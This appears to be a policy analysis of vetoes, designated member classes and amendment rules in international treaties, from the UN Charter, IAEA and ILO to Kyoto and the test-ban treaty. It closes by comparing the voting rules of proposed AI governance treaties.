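A fixed date suited a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, because if the class had stayed open, each new nuclear power would have gained legal recognition and a veto by testing a weapon. But the fixed date also means that India, Israel and Pakistan cannot join unless they give up their nuclear weapons.

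### How two permanent seats changed hands

Article 23 of the UN Charter names the five permanent members of the Security Council and still lists two of them under out-of-date names, "the Republic of China" and "the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics".

The government of the Republic of China moved to Taiwan in 1949, after losing the civil war, but kept China's UN seat for another 22 years. On 25 October 1971 the General Assembly voted 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to recognise the People's Republic as China's only lawful representative. The Assembly treated this as a question of who spoke for an existing member, so nobody had to amend the Charter. The government in Taipei could not use its Security Council veto to block the change, because the decision was made in the Assembly, where it had only one vote.

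The Soviet seat passed to Russia without a vote. In December 1991 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, wrote to the Secretary-General that Russia would continue the Soviet Union's membership, including its permanent seat, with the support of the other states in the Commonwealth of Independent States. No government formally objected. Russia also took the Soviet Union's place as a nuclear-weapon State under the NPT. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory, joined that treaty as non-nuclear states.

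In both cases a new government took over an existing seat. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan want additional permanent seats, which would require a Charter amendment ratified by all five permanent members. UN members have enlarged the Council only once, in 1965, when they added four elected seats without a veto. The permanent members could accept that because it did not change their own rights.

### The "most advanced" members of the IAEA

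The IAEA reserves some seats on its Board of Governors for the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". Under Article VI of its Statute, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the outgoing Board designates ten such members every year. If any of eight regions has no member among the ten, the Board adds the most advanced member from that region. The agency's General Conference elects the other 22 Board members for two-year terms. An elected member must give up its seat at the end of its term, but the Board can designate the same state year after year.

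The Statute does not define "most advanced" further, and the Board decides by a simple majority. Designated members hold only 13 of the 35 seats, so they cannot keep their places by their votes alone. In practice the Board designates much the same states every year.

The best-known exception came in 1977, when the Board replaced South Africa with Egypt as the designated most advanced member in Africa. South Africa was plainly ahead of Egypt on the Statute's test, since it mined uranium and had built its own enrichment plant. But the majority wanted to exclude the apartheid government, and the test was vague enough that it could do so.

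China's arrival caused less trouble. When it joined the agency in 1984, the Statute provided for nine "most advanced" members. Member states amended the Statute to add a tenth, so none of the nine had to lose its place.

Because the Board applies its test every year, it has been able to give a designated seat to India, which the NPT's cut-off date excludes from the nuclear-weapon states. A designated seat, like any Board seat, also gives a party to the NPT a veto over amendments to that treaty.

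### "Chief industrial importance" at the ILO

The ILO, the UN agency that sets labour standards, has a Governing Body of 56 people, of whom 28 represent governments, 14 represent employers and 14 represent workers. Ten of the government seats belong to the members "of chief industrial importance", currently Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The other member states elect governments to the remaining 18.

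Under Article 7 of the ILO constitution, the Governing Body decides "as occasion requires", not at fixed intervals, which states qualify. An impartial committee must consider the question first, and a state that disagrees with the result can appeal to the organisation's annual conference.

Gidney's *The Development Dichotomy* (2022) traces the phrase to the Paris Peace Conference of 1919. Britain wanted permanent seats for the five main victors of the First World War. Belgium's delegate replied that winning a war did not qualify a country to regulate labour, and the conference settled on eight seats for the leading industrial states. A committee of experts in London was to identify them.

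The committee chose seven measures. Four concerned size: the number of industrial workers, the horsepower used in industry, the length of railway track and the size of the merchant fleet. The other three divided workers and horsepower by population, and railway track by area. On each measure the leading state scored 100 and the others scored in proportion. Three of the four size measures counted double, so size accounted for 700 of the 1,000 possible points.

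The eight states selected were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, Japan, Germany, Belgium and Switzerland. All five victors had their seats after all.

India, then a British colony with its own membership, challenged the result within days. Its delegation wanted the count of industrial workers to include farm labourers and artisans, who made up most of India's workforce. Twenty Latin American states and a South African delegate also objected to the number of European seats. When India pressed for an explanation, the British member of the committee admitted that the selection had little statistical basis because there had been no time to collect data. The committee had picked states "popularly supposed to be of chief industrial importance", but had chosen Switzerland for its history of labour regulation. The American member had opposed seats for India and Canada because American opinion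 was hostile to the British Empire having several votes.

The United States then failed to join, and the Governing Body temporarily gave the American seat to Denmark, although India and several other states had higher scores.

The League of Nations, which then heard appeals, ordered new measures for the next term, starting in 1922. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini proposed eight, including migration and the value of each country's output. A committee thought them better than the old ones but dropped them because too few governments could supply the figures.

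The old measures then turned out to give different answers depending on how the committee combined them. With scores out of 100, India came eighth and would replace Switzerland. If the committee instead ranked the states on each measure and combined the ranks, India came eleventh. To see how this can happen, suppose one state scores 90, 5 and 5 on three measures, and another scores 30 on each. The first has the higher total, 100 against 90, but the second ranks higher on two of the three measures. India was like the first state because it was very large but had little industry per person.

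The definition of a worker mattered just as much. India claimed 20 million industrial workers, and the ILO's definition reduced that to 8 million.

India appealed to the League's Council in 1922, with British support, and won. The New Zealand Herald's *The League of Nations* (1922) reported that India had ousted Switzerland and that the British Empire now had three of the eight seats.

Gidney concludes that no such standard can be free of politics, and the episode supports this. But India still gained a seat under the test within three years, without an amendment and against the wishes of states that already had seats. Other changes followed. Brazil replaced the Netherlands in 1948, for example, and a later amendment raised the number of seats from eight to ten. Six of the eight states chosen in 1919 are on the present list.

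The Governing Body agreed in spring 2026 to apply the test again, according to the ILO's *Report of the Chairperson of the Governing Body for the period 2025–26* (2026). It put the new determination on its agenda for November and asked for a proposal on appointing a committee of experts. Only ten of its 56 members come from the governments whose seats are in question.

### Designation by formula

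The IMF's quota formula is only a guide, so new economic data do not change any member's votes until members holding 85 per cent of the votes agree. Under the timber agreement, by contrast, votes depend on trade and forest data, so a country's share can rise without anyone's consent.

### Why a privileged class is hard to abolish

In June 1986 the ILO's conference adopted an amendment to get rid of the ten reserved seats, but forty years later it is still not in force. The amendment would also increase the number of voting members, according to *Bello pushes ratification of amendments to ILO charter*, a report from the Philippine state broadcaster PTV News.

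Article 36 of the ILO constitution, as printed in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974), requires two thirds of the member states (now 125 of 187) to ratify an amendment, including at least five of the ten with reserved seats. Any six of the ten can therefore block an amendment, though no single state can. The 1986 amendment would end the reserved seats, so it can take effect only if at least five of the states that hold them ratify it.

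In 2021 the amendment had fewer than the 125 ratifications it needed, and of the ten, only India and Italy had ratified it. It still needed ratification by at least three of the others: Brazil, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. India may have thought it had little to lose by ratifying, because it would probably win an elected seat in most terms anyway.

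Other amendments suggest that the ten do not explain the whole delay. The ILO dates for entry into force below come from the ILO (2021).

| Amendment | Main change | Designated states that must ratify | Entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILO, 1962 | Larger Governing Body | Five of ten | May 1963 |
| ILO, 1972 | Larger Governing Body | Five of ten | November 1974 |
| ILO, 1986 | Larger Governing Body, no reserved seats | Five of ten | Not in force |
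| ILO, 1997 | Conference can repeal obsolete conventions | Five of ten | October 2015 |
| IAEA, 1999 | Larger Board | None | Not in force |

The amendments of 1962 and 1972 enlarged the same Governing Body under the same rule but did not change the reserved seats. Each took less than two and a half years, which suggests that the ten states were the obstacle in 1986.

The 1997 amendment, by contrast, did not threaten anybody's seat, yet it still took eighteen years to enter into force. A note on the ILO's *Instrument for the Amendment of the Constitution of the International Labour Organisation* (1997), written when the organisation had 175 members, records 73 of the 117 ratifications then needed. Six of the ten designated states had already ratified, one more than the rule required, so the rest of the membership was holding up the amendment.

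Many governments never get round to ratifying. The Philippines has no reserved seat and would gain from the 1986 amendment, but it did not ratify it for decades. Its labour secretary, Silvestre Bello, told PTV News that this was "just a case of oversight".

The IAEA's 1999 amendment shows how long inaction can delay a change even when no particular state has to agree. The amendment would enlarge the Board from 35 to 43 seats, and it needs acceptance by two thirds of the members, which meant 120 states in 2025. The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) listed 68 acceptances by June of that year, only four more than two years earlier, even though the Director General had been raising the matter with governments. The Dutch government's Treaty Database entry, *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*, shows that Niger and Senegal had brought the number to 70 by April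 2026.

Of the 70 states that have accepted, 41 did so by the end of 2004. Since then about four more have accepted every three years, and at that rate the 50 still needed would take until the 2060s. The number required also rises by two for every three states that join the IAEA.

The United States, Russia, China and India have not accepted the amendment. All four normally have designated seats, and a larger Board would dilute their votes. But France, the United Kingdom, Germany and Japan are in the same position, and they had all accepted it by the end of 2001. Egypt, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria have not accepted it, although they could expect to sit on a larger Board more often.

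The amendment also requires the Board and the General Conference each to approve, by 90 per cent of those voting, a list that assigns every member to a region. This probably discourages some governments, because the two bodies would have to settle where Israel belongs, which its neighbours have long disputed.

Still, the IAEA's members could meet the two-thirds requirement without any of the four large countries that have not accepted, if 50 others did. In the ILO, by contrast, even if all 177 members outside the ten ratified the 1986 amendment, it would not enter into force until five of the ten had also ratified it.

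## What happens when a designated state refuses?

The effect of a designated state's refusal has varied widely between treaties, depending in large part on what that state stood to lose if nothing changed. In 1963 four of the five permanent members of the Security Council declined to vote for enlarging it, yet all five had ratified the change by August 1965. India's refusal to join the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has helped to keep it out of force since 1996. Russia held up the Kyoto Protocol for about three years and obtained several concessions.

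### The Security Council, 1963 to 1965

When the United Nations began in 1945, 13 of its 51 members were African or Asian. By 1965, 61 of 114 were, but the Security Council still had only six elected seats. African, Asian and Latin American states agreed on an amendment to the Charter that would add four elected seats, expanding the Council to 15 members, and raise the votes needed for a decision from seven to nine. A second amendment would enlarge the Economic and Social Council from 18 members to 27.

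The UN General Assembly adopted the Security Council amendment on 17 December 1963 by 97 votes to 11, with 4 abstentions, according to the record of its *1285th Plenary Meeting* (1963). The ratification dates come from the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*.

| Permanent member | Vote in December 1963 | Ratification in 1965 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Against | 10 February |
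| United Kingdom | Abstained | 4 June |
| China (the government in Taipei) | In favour | 2 August |
| France | Against | 24 August |
| United States | Abstained | 31 August |

The amendments entered into force on the day the United States ratified them. More than 90 states had ratified by then and only 76 were needed, so the last remaining requirement was a permanent member's consent.

None of the four had opposed enlargement in principle. The Soviet delegate argued that any amendment would be illegal while the People's Republic of China had no seat at the UN, because Article 108 required all five permanent members, including China, to ratify it. France said the decision was too hasty and should be unanimous. The British and American delegates complained that the text had changed at the last moment. The United States had been ready to vote for a Security Council of 13 members, and would have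 voted against 15 at the committee's previous meeting.

The sponsors planned for a refusal. In the record of the UN General Assembly's *Special Political Committee, 429th Meeting*, the Algerian delegate asked the great powers to abstain if they could not vote in favour, because a negative vote would make it harder for their governments and parliaments to change position later. The Egyptian delegate pointed out that the Soviet objection was really to ratification, for which governments would have until September 1965, so the Soviet Union could let the Assembly adopt the text and see whether the dispute over China's seat had progressed by then. The Soviet Union and France still voted against the text, but their votes did not affect the outcome.

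The best evidence of why a permanent member changed its mind comes from the United States. In April 1965, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and his officials explained the amendments to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations (*United Nations Charter Amendments*, 1965). They said the United States would keep its seat and its veto under the amendments. If the Council stayed at 11 members, the African and Asian states would try to take existing seats from Western Europe and Latin America. They could do this without amending the Charter, because the Assembly elects the non-permanent members and no state has a veto there. The officials also calculated that the United States, Britain, France and China, together with the two West European and two Latin American members, would have eight of the nine votes needed in the larger Council. They would then need only one African or Asian supporter.

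The Soviet change is harder to explain. Rusk told the senators that Moscow had given no reason, and guessed that it was thinking of its standing with African and Asian countries. His guess is plausible, since Albania, then an ally of Beijing, had accused the Soviet delegate during the 1963 debate of using China as a pretext for refusing those countries' demands. The Soviet Union later noted that Beijing had announced it would not object to the amendments even before it got its seat, which removed the main Soviet argument. The Heritage Foundation's *A Narrow Path to Reforming the U.N. Security Council* attributes the permanent members' ratifications in general to political dynamics and the new members' rising influence.

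The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia and Hungary declared that the ratification from Taipei had no legal force, since they recognised only the government in Beijing. If they were right, one of the five required ratifications was missing and the amendments should not have taken effect. But all three had ratified the amendments themselves, and the UN treated the amendments as binding on every member state.

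Like the 1965 enlargement, the two later amendments to the Charter left the permanent members' seats and vetoes unchanged. One enlarged the Economic and Social Council again, and the other adjusted the rule for calling a conference to review the Charter. According to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*, these took 21 and 30 months respectively to enter into force. No amendment that would reduce a permanent member's rights has ever reached ratification, so nobody knows how long one would take to enter into force.

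### How the test-ban treaty got its list

The negotiators of the test-ban treaty wanted it to bind every state that had nuclear weapons or might soon build them. Britain, China and Russia in particular insisted that it not take effect without India, Israel and Pakistan. Naming the last three alongside the five nuclear-weapon States would have come close to recognising them as nuclear powers, so the drafters looked for a neutral criterion that would include them.

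An early version of the rule required ratification by states that were to host certain stations in the treaty's monitoring network. In June 1996 India withdrew its stations from the plan. The chairman of the talks, the Dutch diplomat Jaap Ramaker, then switched to the present rule, which covers states that have nuclear reactors and took part in the Conference on Disarmament. India could not easily avoid being covered by this rule. Membership of the Conference was counted as of 18 June 1996, the day after it admitted 23 new members, including Israel and North Korea.

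India wanted the nuclear powers to commit themselves to disarm by a fixed date, and complained that the treaty would let them go on improving their weapons in laboratories. It also objected to being on the list. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, had already announced that India would not sign, and India argued that after this announcement other states had no right to make the treaty depend on its consent. The list does not oblige India to join, but it makes India responsible for keeping the treaty from taking effect for everyone else, and Indian officials expected pressure or even sanctions to follow.

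In August 1996 India blocked the Conference on Disarmament, which works by consensus, from adopting the text. Australia took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. This bypassed India's veto in the Conference, but the treaty itself gave India another veto, which the Assembly could not override.

### The nine missing ratifications

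The treaty still lacks ratification by nine of the 44 listed states. India, North Korea and Pakistan have never signed it. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48; approval required two thirds. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023.

Russia said it withdrew its ratification to put itself in the same position as the United States. It remained a signatory, kept its monitoring stations running and said it would test only if the United States did so first. The withdrawal had little direct legal effect, because eight other required states had not ratified the treaty and it could not enter into force without them. A weakness of requiring every listed state's consent is that once one state has refused and looks unlikely to change its mind, another can withhold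 or withdraw its consent without being responsible for the result.

Much of the treaty still works. The signatories set up a preparatory commission in Vienna in 1996, and it has built about 300 of the 337 planned monitoring stations and laboratories. The stations monitor for explosions underground, in the oceans and in the atmosphere, and sample the air for radioactive particles. The network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

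A norm against testing has also developed. India and Pakistan both tested in May 1998, less than two years after India refused to sign. From then until the end of 2025, only North Korea announced a nuclear explosion. Signatories also have a general duty under the Vienna Convention not to defeat a treaty's purpose while they decide whether to ratify, although a state can end that duty by making clear that it will not join.

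The main thing missing is on-site inspection. Until the treaty is in force, no state can demand that inspectors visit the site of a suspicious tremor picked up by the monitoring network. Voluntary restraint is also easier to abandon than a binding ban. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the United States to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

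The treaty provides for conferences at which the states that have ratified can look for ways to speed up the remaining ratifications. These states have met roughly every two years since 1999, but they cannot waive the requirement. The willing states could in principle agree among themselves to treat the ban as binding, but that would do little to prevent testing by the nine.

The list may have been a mistake. If the treaty had instead needed, say, 60 ratifications from any states, it would have been in force for more than twenty years, with inspections available among its members. But Britain, China and Russia might not have accepted that in 1996, because it would have limited their own weapons while leaving India free to test.

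### Russia's price for the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol had no list of this kind, but it needed ratification by industrialised countries that accounted for 55 per cent of the group's 1990 emissions. The official shares were as follows.

| State or group | Share of 1990 emissions |
|---|---|
| United States | 36.1% |
| European Union (15 members) | 24.2% |
| Russia | 17.4% |
| Japan | 8.5% |
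| All others | 13.8% |

The Kyoto Protocol could enter into force only if the industrialised states that ratified it accounted for at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. When governments adopted it in 1997, no state could block it alone, because even without the United States the others had 63.9 per cent. In March 2001 the Bush administration announced that it would not ratify. Without Russia as well, the remaining states had only 46.5 per cent, so Russia now had a veto, although the protocol's text did not give it one.

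Japan nearly had a veto too. Without the United States and Japan, the other states had 55.4 per cent, just enough if all of them ratified. Australia, with 2.1 per cent, announced in June 2002 that it would not. Japan ratified that same month, but if it had still been undecided, it could have stopped the protocol alone.

Russia got some of what it wanted quite early. Under the protocol, countries could count part of the carbon absorbed by their managed forests towards their targets, up to a limit. In July 2001 governments set Russia's limit at 17.63 million tonnes of carbon a year. Russia asked for more, and at Marrakesh in November governments raised the limit to 33 million. The increase equalled about 56 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 280 million over the five years the targets covered.

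That was less valuable than it looks. Russia's target was to keep its emissions at their 1990 level, and the collapse of Soviet industry had cut them by roughly a third. Russia already had far more emission allowances than it needed, and the American refusal had removed the largest likely buyer.

The more important concession probably concerned trade. Russia wanted to join the World Trade Organization (WTO) and needed the European Union's agreement, but the two sides had been arguing over the price of Russian gas, which was far lower for Russian industry than for European customers. In a deal on 21 May 2004, Russia promised to raise prices gradually and the EU dropped its demand for much larger changes. The same day, President Putin said that the EU had met Russia halfway and that this was bound to have a positive effect on Russia's attitude to Kyoto. Both sides denied a formal exchange,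 and the EU had its own reasons for wanting Russia in the WTO.

Russia ratified in November 2004. That raised the total from 44.2 to 61.6 per cent, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005. Russia had gained forest credits and an easier trade deal without taking on a target that required it to cut emissions.

The choice of threshold determined which states could bargain. At 65 per cent, the United States could have blocked the protocol alone. At 40 per cent, the others could have gone ahead without the United States or Russia, and Russia would have had much less leverage. The weighted threshold allowed the protocol to enter into force even though the United States, the largest emitter, refused to join. A list of required states that included the United States would have prevented this. However, the protocol took effect without limiting the largest emitter's emissions.

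### Why states adopt vetoes and weighted votes

Political scientists who study these rules have mostly asked why states choose them. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) argued that governments design institutions to fit the problems they face. They predicted, among other things, that states that contribute more to an institution will get more say in running it, and that each state will want more control when it is unsure how things will turn out. The IMF's weighted votes fit the first prediction, and the Antarctic claimants' insistence on consensus arguably fits the second.

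Koremenos later tested a number of such ideas in *The Continent of International Law* (2016). She drew a random sample of 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the United Nations' treaty collection, and compared their provisions with the kind of problem each agreement dealt with. Random sampling helps here because the famous treaties that people usually discuss, such as the UN Charter and the NPT, are unusual. She found, among other things, that states are more likely to give an agreement a limited term when they are uncertain about the future. The NPT's 25-year term is an example.

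Blake and Lockwood Payton (2015), in *Balancing Design Objectives*, collected the voting rules of more than 200 intergovernmental organisations and distinguished between unanimity, majority voting and weighted voting. They theorise that founders want three things that can conflict: control over the organisation, members that comply with its decisions, and an organisation that can respond to new events. A veto gives a state control and ensures that it never has to comply with a decision it opposed, but makes the organisation slower to respond. Their statistical analysis supported the idea that founders balance these aims differently depending on the issue and the members' preferences.

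This research explains where voting rules come from but contains much less about their effects, such as whether an organisation with vetoes achieves more or less than it would without them.

### When a threat not to proceed is credible

The economist Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) uses game theory to study the closely related question of how many states an environmental treaty should require before it takes effect. A simplified example shows the main idea.

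Suppose ten identical countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 5, and each country's cut is worth 2 to every one of the ten. No country will act alone, since it would pay 5 to gain 2. If all ten act, each gains 20 and pays 5, for a net gain of 15. But if only nine act, the tenth gains 18 and pays nothing, so each country would like to be the one that stays out.

A rule that the treaty takes effect only if all ten countries ratify seems to solve this. It gives every country a veto, but a country that refuses now gets nothing instead of 18, so it does better to join and get 15.

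However, the other nine may not keep to the rule. If one country refuses, the nine can still get 13 each by making a new treaty without it, which is better than nothing. A country that expects this will refuse after all. The threat to abandon the treaty is fully credible only when the remaining states would do better with no treaty. In this example that happens when the treaty has three members, because if one refuses, the remaining two would each pay 5 to gain 4.

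The model leaves out a lot, including differences in size and any benefit from bargaining, but it helps explain the cases above. The test-ban treaty's requirement has not put enough pressure on the nine missing states to ratify, partly because most other states have kept refraining from tests and paying for the monitoring network, which already gives the nine much of what the treaty would. Kyoto's threshold put no pressure on the United States because the protocol could enter into force without it.

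Barrett's remedy is to make states worse off if they stay out, and his favourite example is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade in the controlled substances with countries that have not joined. A country that stayed out would lose access to supplies and markets, and would lose more as membership grew. The restrictions worked on states that had no veto, which suggests that the benefits reserved for members can matter more than the rule on entry into force.

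### The selection problem

Comparing treaties that have vetoes with treaties that do not would give a misleading measure of the effect of vetoes, because powerful states insist on them where a decision could hurt them most. Those are also the subjects on which agreement is hardest.

Suppose there are ten treaties on difficult subjects and ten on easy ones. Members amend 30 per cent of the difficult treaties and 70 per cent of the easy ones, whether or not a treaty has a veto. If eight of the difficult treaties and two of the easy ones have a veto, then on average members will amend 38 per cent of the treaties with a veto and 62 per cent of those without. The veto appears to cut the amendment rate by 24 percentage points, but the whole difference arises because more of the difficult treaties have a veto.

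Researchers can compare treaties on similar subjects, but they cannot observe everything that made a government demand a veto. Some of the bias also runs in the other direction. Without a veto, a powerful state might have stayed out of a treaty or prevented it from being concluded, and samples omit treaties that were never concluded. They also omit proposals that nobody made because a veto was certain.

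Rule changes within one organisation give better evidence, since much else stays the same. The European Union moved a number of subjects from unanimity to weighted majority voting in the 1980s and 1990s. Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, found that between 1984 and 1995, legislative proposals that ministers could adopt by majority went through faster than those that needed unanimity. The comparison is still imperfect because governments chose which subjects to move, and they probably gave up their vetoes most readily where they expected to agree.

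Histories of single treaties avoid some of these problems because they record what a state did with its veto and sometimes why. In the 1991 test-ban conference and the IMF reform of 2010, the consent of particular states was the obstacle, since the required majority was there without them. Such cases can show that a veto stopped or delayed a decision, but not that the treaty would have been better without the veto, because the state that used it might never have joined without one.

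## What decision rules do proposed AI treaties contain?

Published drafts of AI treaties differ on whether the leading developer states, where companies build the most capable systems, should have a veto. A draft agreement led by the United States and China gives both a veto, a draft treaty for all countries lets a majority outvote them, and a plan for a joint AI project gives a veto to the United States but not to China. None of these texts provides for a vote on extension. The first two would last indefinitely, while the joint project's founding treaty has a deadline for replacing it but no rule for what happens if governments miss that deadline.

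### An agreement run by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believes that *superintelligence*, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft agreement to stop anyone building superintelligence until researchers can do so safely, which might take decades. Any state could join.

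The agreement limits how much computation developers can use to train an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a level that several models already exceeded in 2025, and requires approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its initial members are the United States and China, and its decisions need consensus under Article III, so each country has a veto. Each can also veto decisions by the Coalition Technical Body, the experts who maintain the training limits and other technical rules.

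Article IV also requires both American and Chinese inspectors to give written approval before any training run between the two limits can start, whichever country it is in. A French company would need American and Chinese approval, but France would have no say over American or Chinese runs. Joining the council would not change this, because the clause names the two states, not the council's members.

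Better training methods produce more capable systems from the same amount of computation, so the limits may have to change quickly. The head of the technical body, the director-general, can therefore change a limit at once if waiting would be a security risk, but the change ends after thirty days unless the council approves it. Suppose the director-general lowered the upper limit to 10²³ on 1 June. If China withheld its approval, the limit would return to 10²⁴ at the start of July, even if every other party wanted to keep the lower one. (The draft does not make clear whether China could also veto the change during the thirty days.)

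The old limit thus stays in place by default, and it becomes weaker as training methods improve. One state could make the agreement less strict in practice by blocking updates.

The United States and China can also block inspections of their own sites. Article X lets any party request a *challenge inspection* of a suspicious site, but the council must approve it by consensus. The draft partly compensates by having each of the two states run its own verification, using its intelligence services and everything the technical body learns. Under Article XII, any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project may also act without the council's prior approval, through sanctions or, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on the hardware. The council reviews such actions afterwards. Vetoing an inspection would therefore be risky, because it might make rivals more suspicious and would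 not stop them from acting.

Under Article XIV of the MIRI draft, an amendment takes effect once the council reaches consensus. The council must circulate its proposals with an explanation. Other parties may make recommendations but have no vote, and the draft does not require ratification. If 60 states had joined and the council still had two members, those two could change the agreement for the other 58. The Antarctic Treaty gives states two years to accept an amendment or leave, but the MIRI draft does not. The draft's commentary says amendments need "substantial support from the parties", but the article does not require it.

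Amending a treaty without ratification could avoid delays like the IMF's five-year wait for Congress, but an American president might still need the Senate's approval under domestic law.

Scher and colleagues give two main reasons for such a small council. They consider the United States and China the main states whose participation any AI agreement needs, and they want the agreement to be easy to adapt, which is simpler when few parties have to agree. A rough calculation supports the second reason. If each state with a veto had a 90 per cent chance of accepting a sensible change, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 81 per cent with two states, 59 per cent with five, and only 3 per cent with the 33 that can block an amendment to the NPT. Governments influence one another, so the true differences are probably smaller.

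The draft leaves the council's membership to negotiation, and the council could grow to include other states with power over AI development. But adding members would change the agreement's governance and so require an amendment, which either the United States or China could block. Like the Antarctic consultative parties, they would have a reason to do so, because every new member would gain a veto. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement says the council would consist of these two states "initially and perhaps ultimately".

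Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration. A party may leave on 12 months' notice, under the same "extraordinary events" condition as in the NPT. But during those 12 months it must hand over or disable its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. After it leaves, the other parties may still use force to stop it from building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. A small state might have to comply, but it is hard to see who could make the United States or China give up its chips.

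The draft also does not cover what happens to the council if one of its two members leaves. If the United States withdrew, China would be the only member left and, on a literal reading, could amend the agreement alone.

### A treaty that lets a majority decide

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It has the same training limits, the same unlimited duration and almost the same withdrawal clause, but very different voting rules.

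All parties would belong to a new International Superintelligence Agency and have one vote each in its conference. The agency's Executive Council would have 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and the conference would elect states from different regions to the other ten for two-year terms. Each council member would have one vote, and most decisions would need a simple majority.

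The permanent members would have guaranteed seats but no veto. If all 15 members voted, eight votes would be enough to change a training limit, so the ten elected members could do it even if all five permanent members objected. Appointing or dismissing the director-general takes two thirds, or ten votes, so the five permanent members could not block that either. Technical changes need a majority of those present and voting, and the council can meet with only ten members present, so six states could decide them.

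An urgent change to a limit again ends after thirty days unless the council approves it, but here a majority can make it permanent. A majority can also order a challenge inspection in the United States or China even if that country objects.

The two MIRI texts also differ on whether a developer can start a training run between the two limits without a reply to its application. The treaty draft allows this if the agency has neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days, while the US–China agreement requires both inspectors to sign first.

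Amending the treaty is much harder than changing its limits. Any party may propose an amendment, and a third of the parties must support considering it. Normally, every party must then accept the amendment for it to pass, but if the Executive Council recommends it, it passes unless a party rejects it within 90 days. Any party can therefore block an amendment by not accepting it, but has to object if the council has recommended it.

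The wording of the ordinary route is less clear. All parties must accept "(with no negative votes)", which could mean either that an abstention doesn't block acceptance or that every party must expressly consent. The annotations describe the draft as an illustration by people who are "not well-versed in international law", and a diplomat would probably want to settle such points.

Under this treaty, the United States could block a change to the agency's voting rules but not a reduction in the limit on training, which might matter much more to its companies. If the United States lost a vote on the limit, it could comply or leave the treaty, and leaving would mean giving up its large chip clusters.

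The annotations justify the five permanent seats by comparison with the NPT, on the grounds that it would probably have failed without the five nuclear-weapon States. But France and China stayed out of the NPT for its first 22 years. Simple majorities are better justified, because they let technical experts respond quickly without any one government being able to stop them.

The annotations also suggest starting with an agreement between the United States and China alone and bringing in other states later. The draft sets up a larger organisation because it is meant to show what would work if many governments already saw a common interest in stopping superintelligence.

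### Forethought's joint AI project

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a treaty to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) rather than prevent it. The paper defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Member states would stop training the most advanced models outside a shared project, which would contract the work out to one or more companies. The proposal, "Intelsat for AGI", takes its name and much of its design from the satellite organisation Intelsat. Forethought presents the proposal as tentative and unfinished.

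There would be nine founding members. Five of them (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are important to the supply of AI chips. Forethought leaves China out because it presumes the United States would not accept China as a founder, and leaves Taiwan out to make China more likely to join later.

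Votes depend on equity, the share of the project that each state owns.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Eight other founders together | 15% |
| Reserved for countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to later members, including companies | 23% |

Most decisions need a simple majority of votes, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These include which values to build into the AI, when to deploy it and whether to release it publicly.

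Both conditions have to hold, so there are two ways to block a major decision. The United States can block one alone, because everybody else together has only 48 per cent of the votes. Any four founders can also block one, because only five would be left to support it. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares, four of them would hold just 7.5 per cent of the votes.

The United States and the other founders together have 67 per cent of the votes, just over the two thirds they need. If the eight smaller founders had equal shares and one dissented, the remaining founders would have about 65.1 per cent and would need support from later members. If three dissented, the other six could still satisfy the founders' condition, but they would have only 61.4 per cent and would need another 5.3 percentage points. Later members and countries in good standing together have at most 33 per cent, so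 they cannot block a decision that all nine founders support.

This calculation assumes that all the equity carries votes, but equity bought by companies and shares the project has not yet sold would carry none. It is unclear whether the reserved 10 per cent carries votes, since it goes partly to countries that are not members. Only countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment would sit on the project's board, and most of the countries in good standing would own much less than that.

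| Equity that carries votes | American share of votes |
|---|---|
| All of it | 52.0% |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% |
| Only the founders' equity | 77.6% |

The United States reaches two thirds of the votes on its own if 22 per cent or more of the equity carries no votes. This would almost certainly be so at the start, before other countries had bought any equity. Only the founders' condition would then stop the United States from taking major decisions alone.

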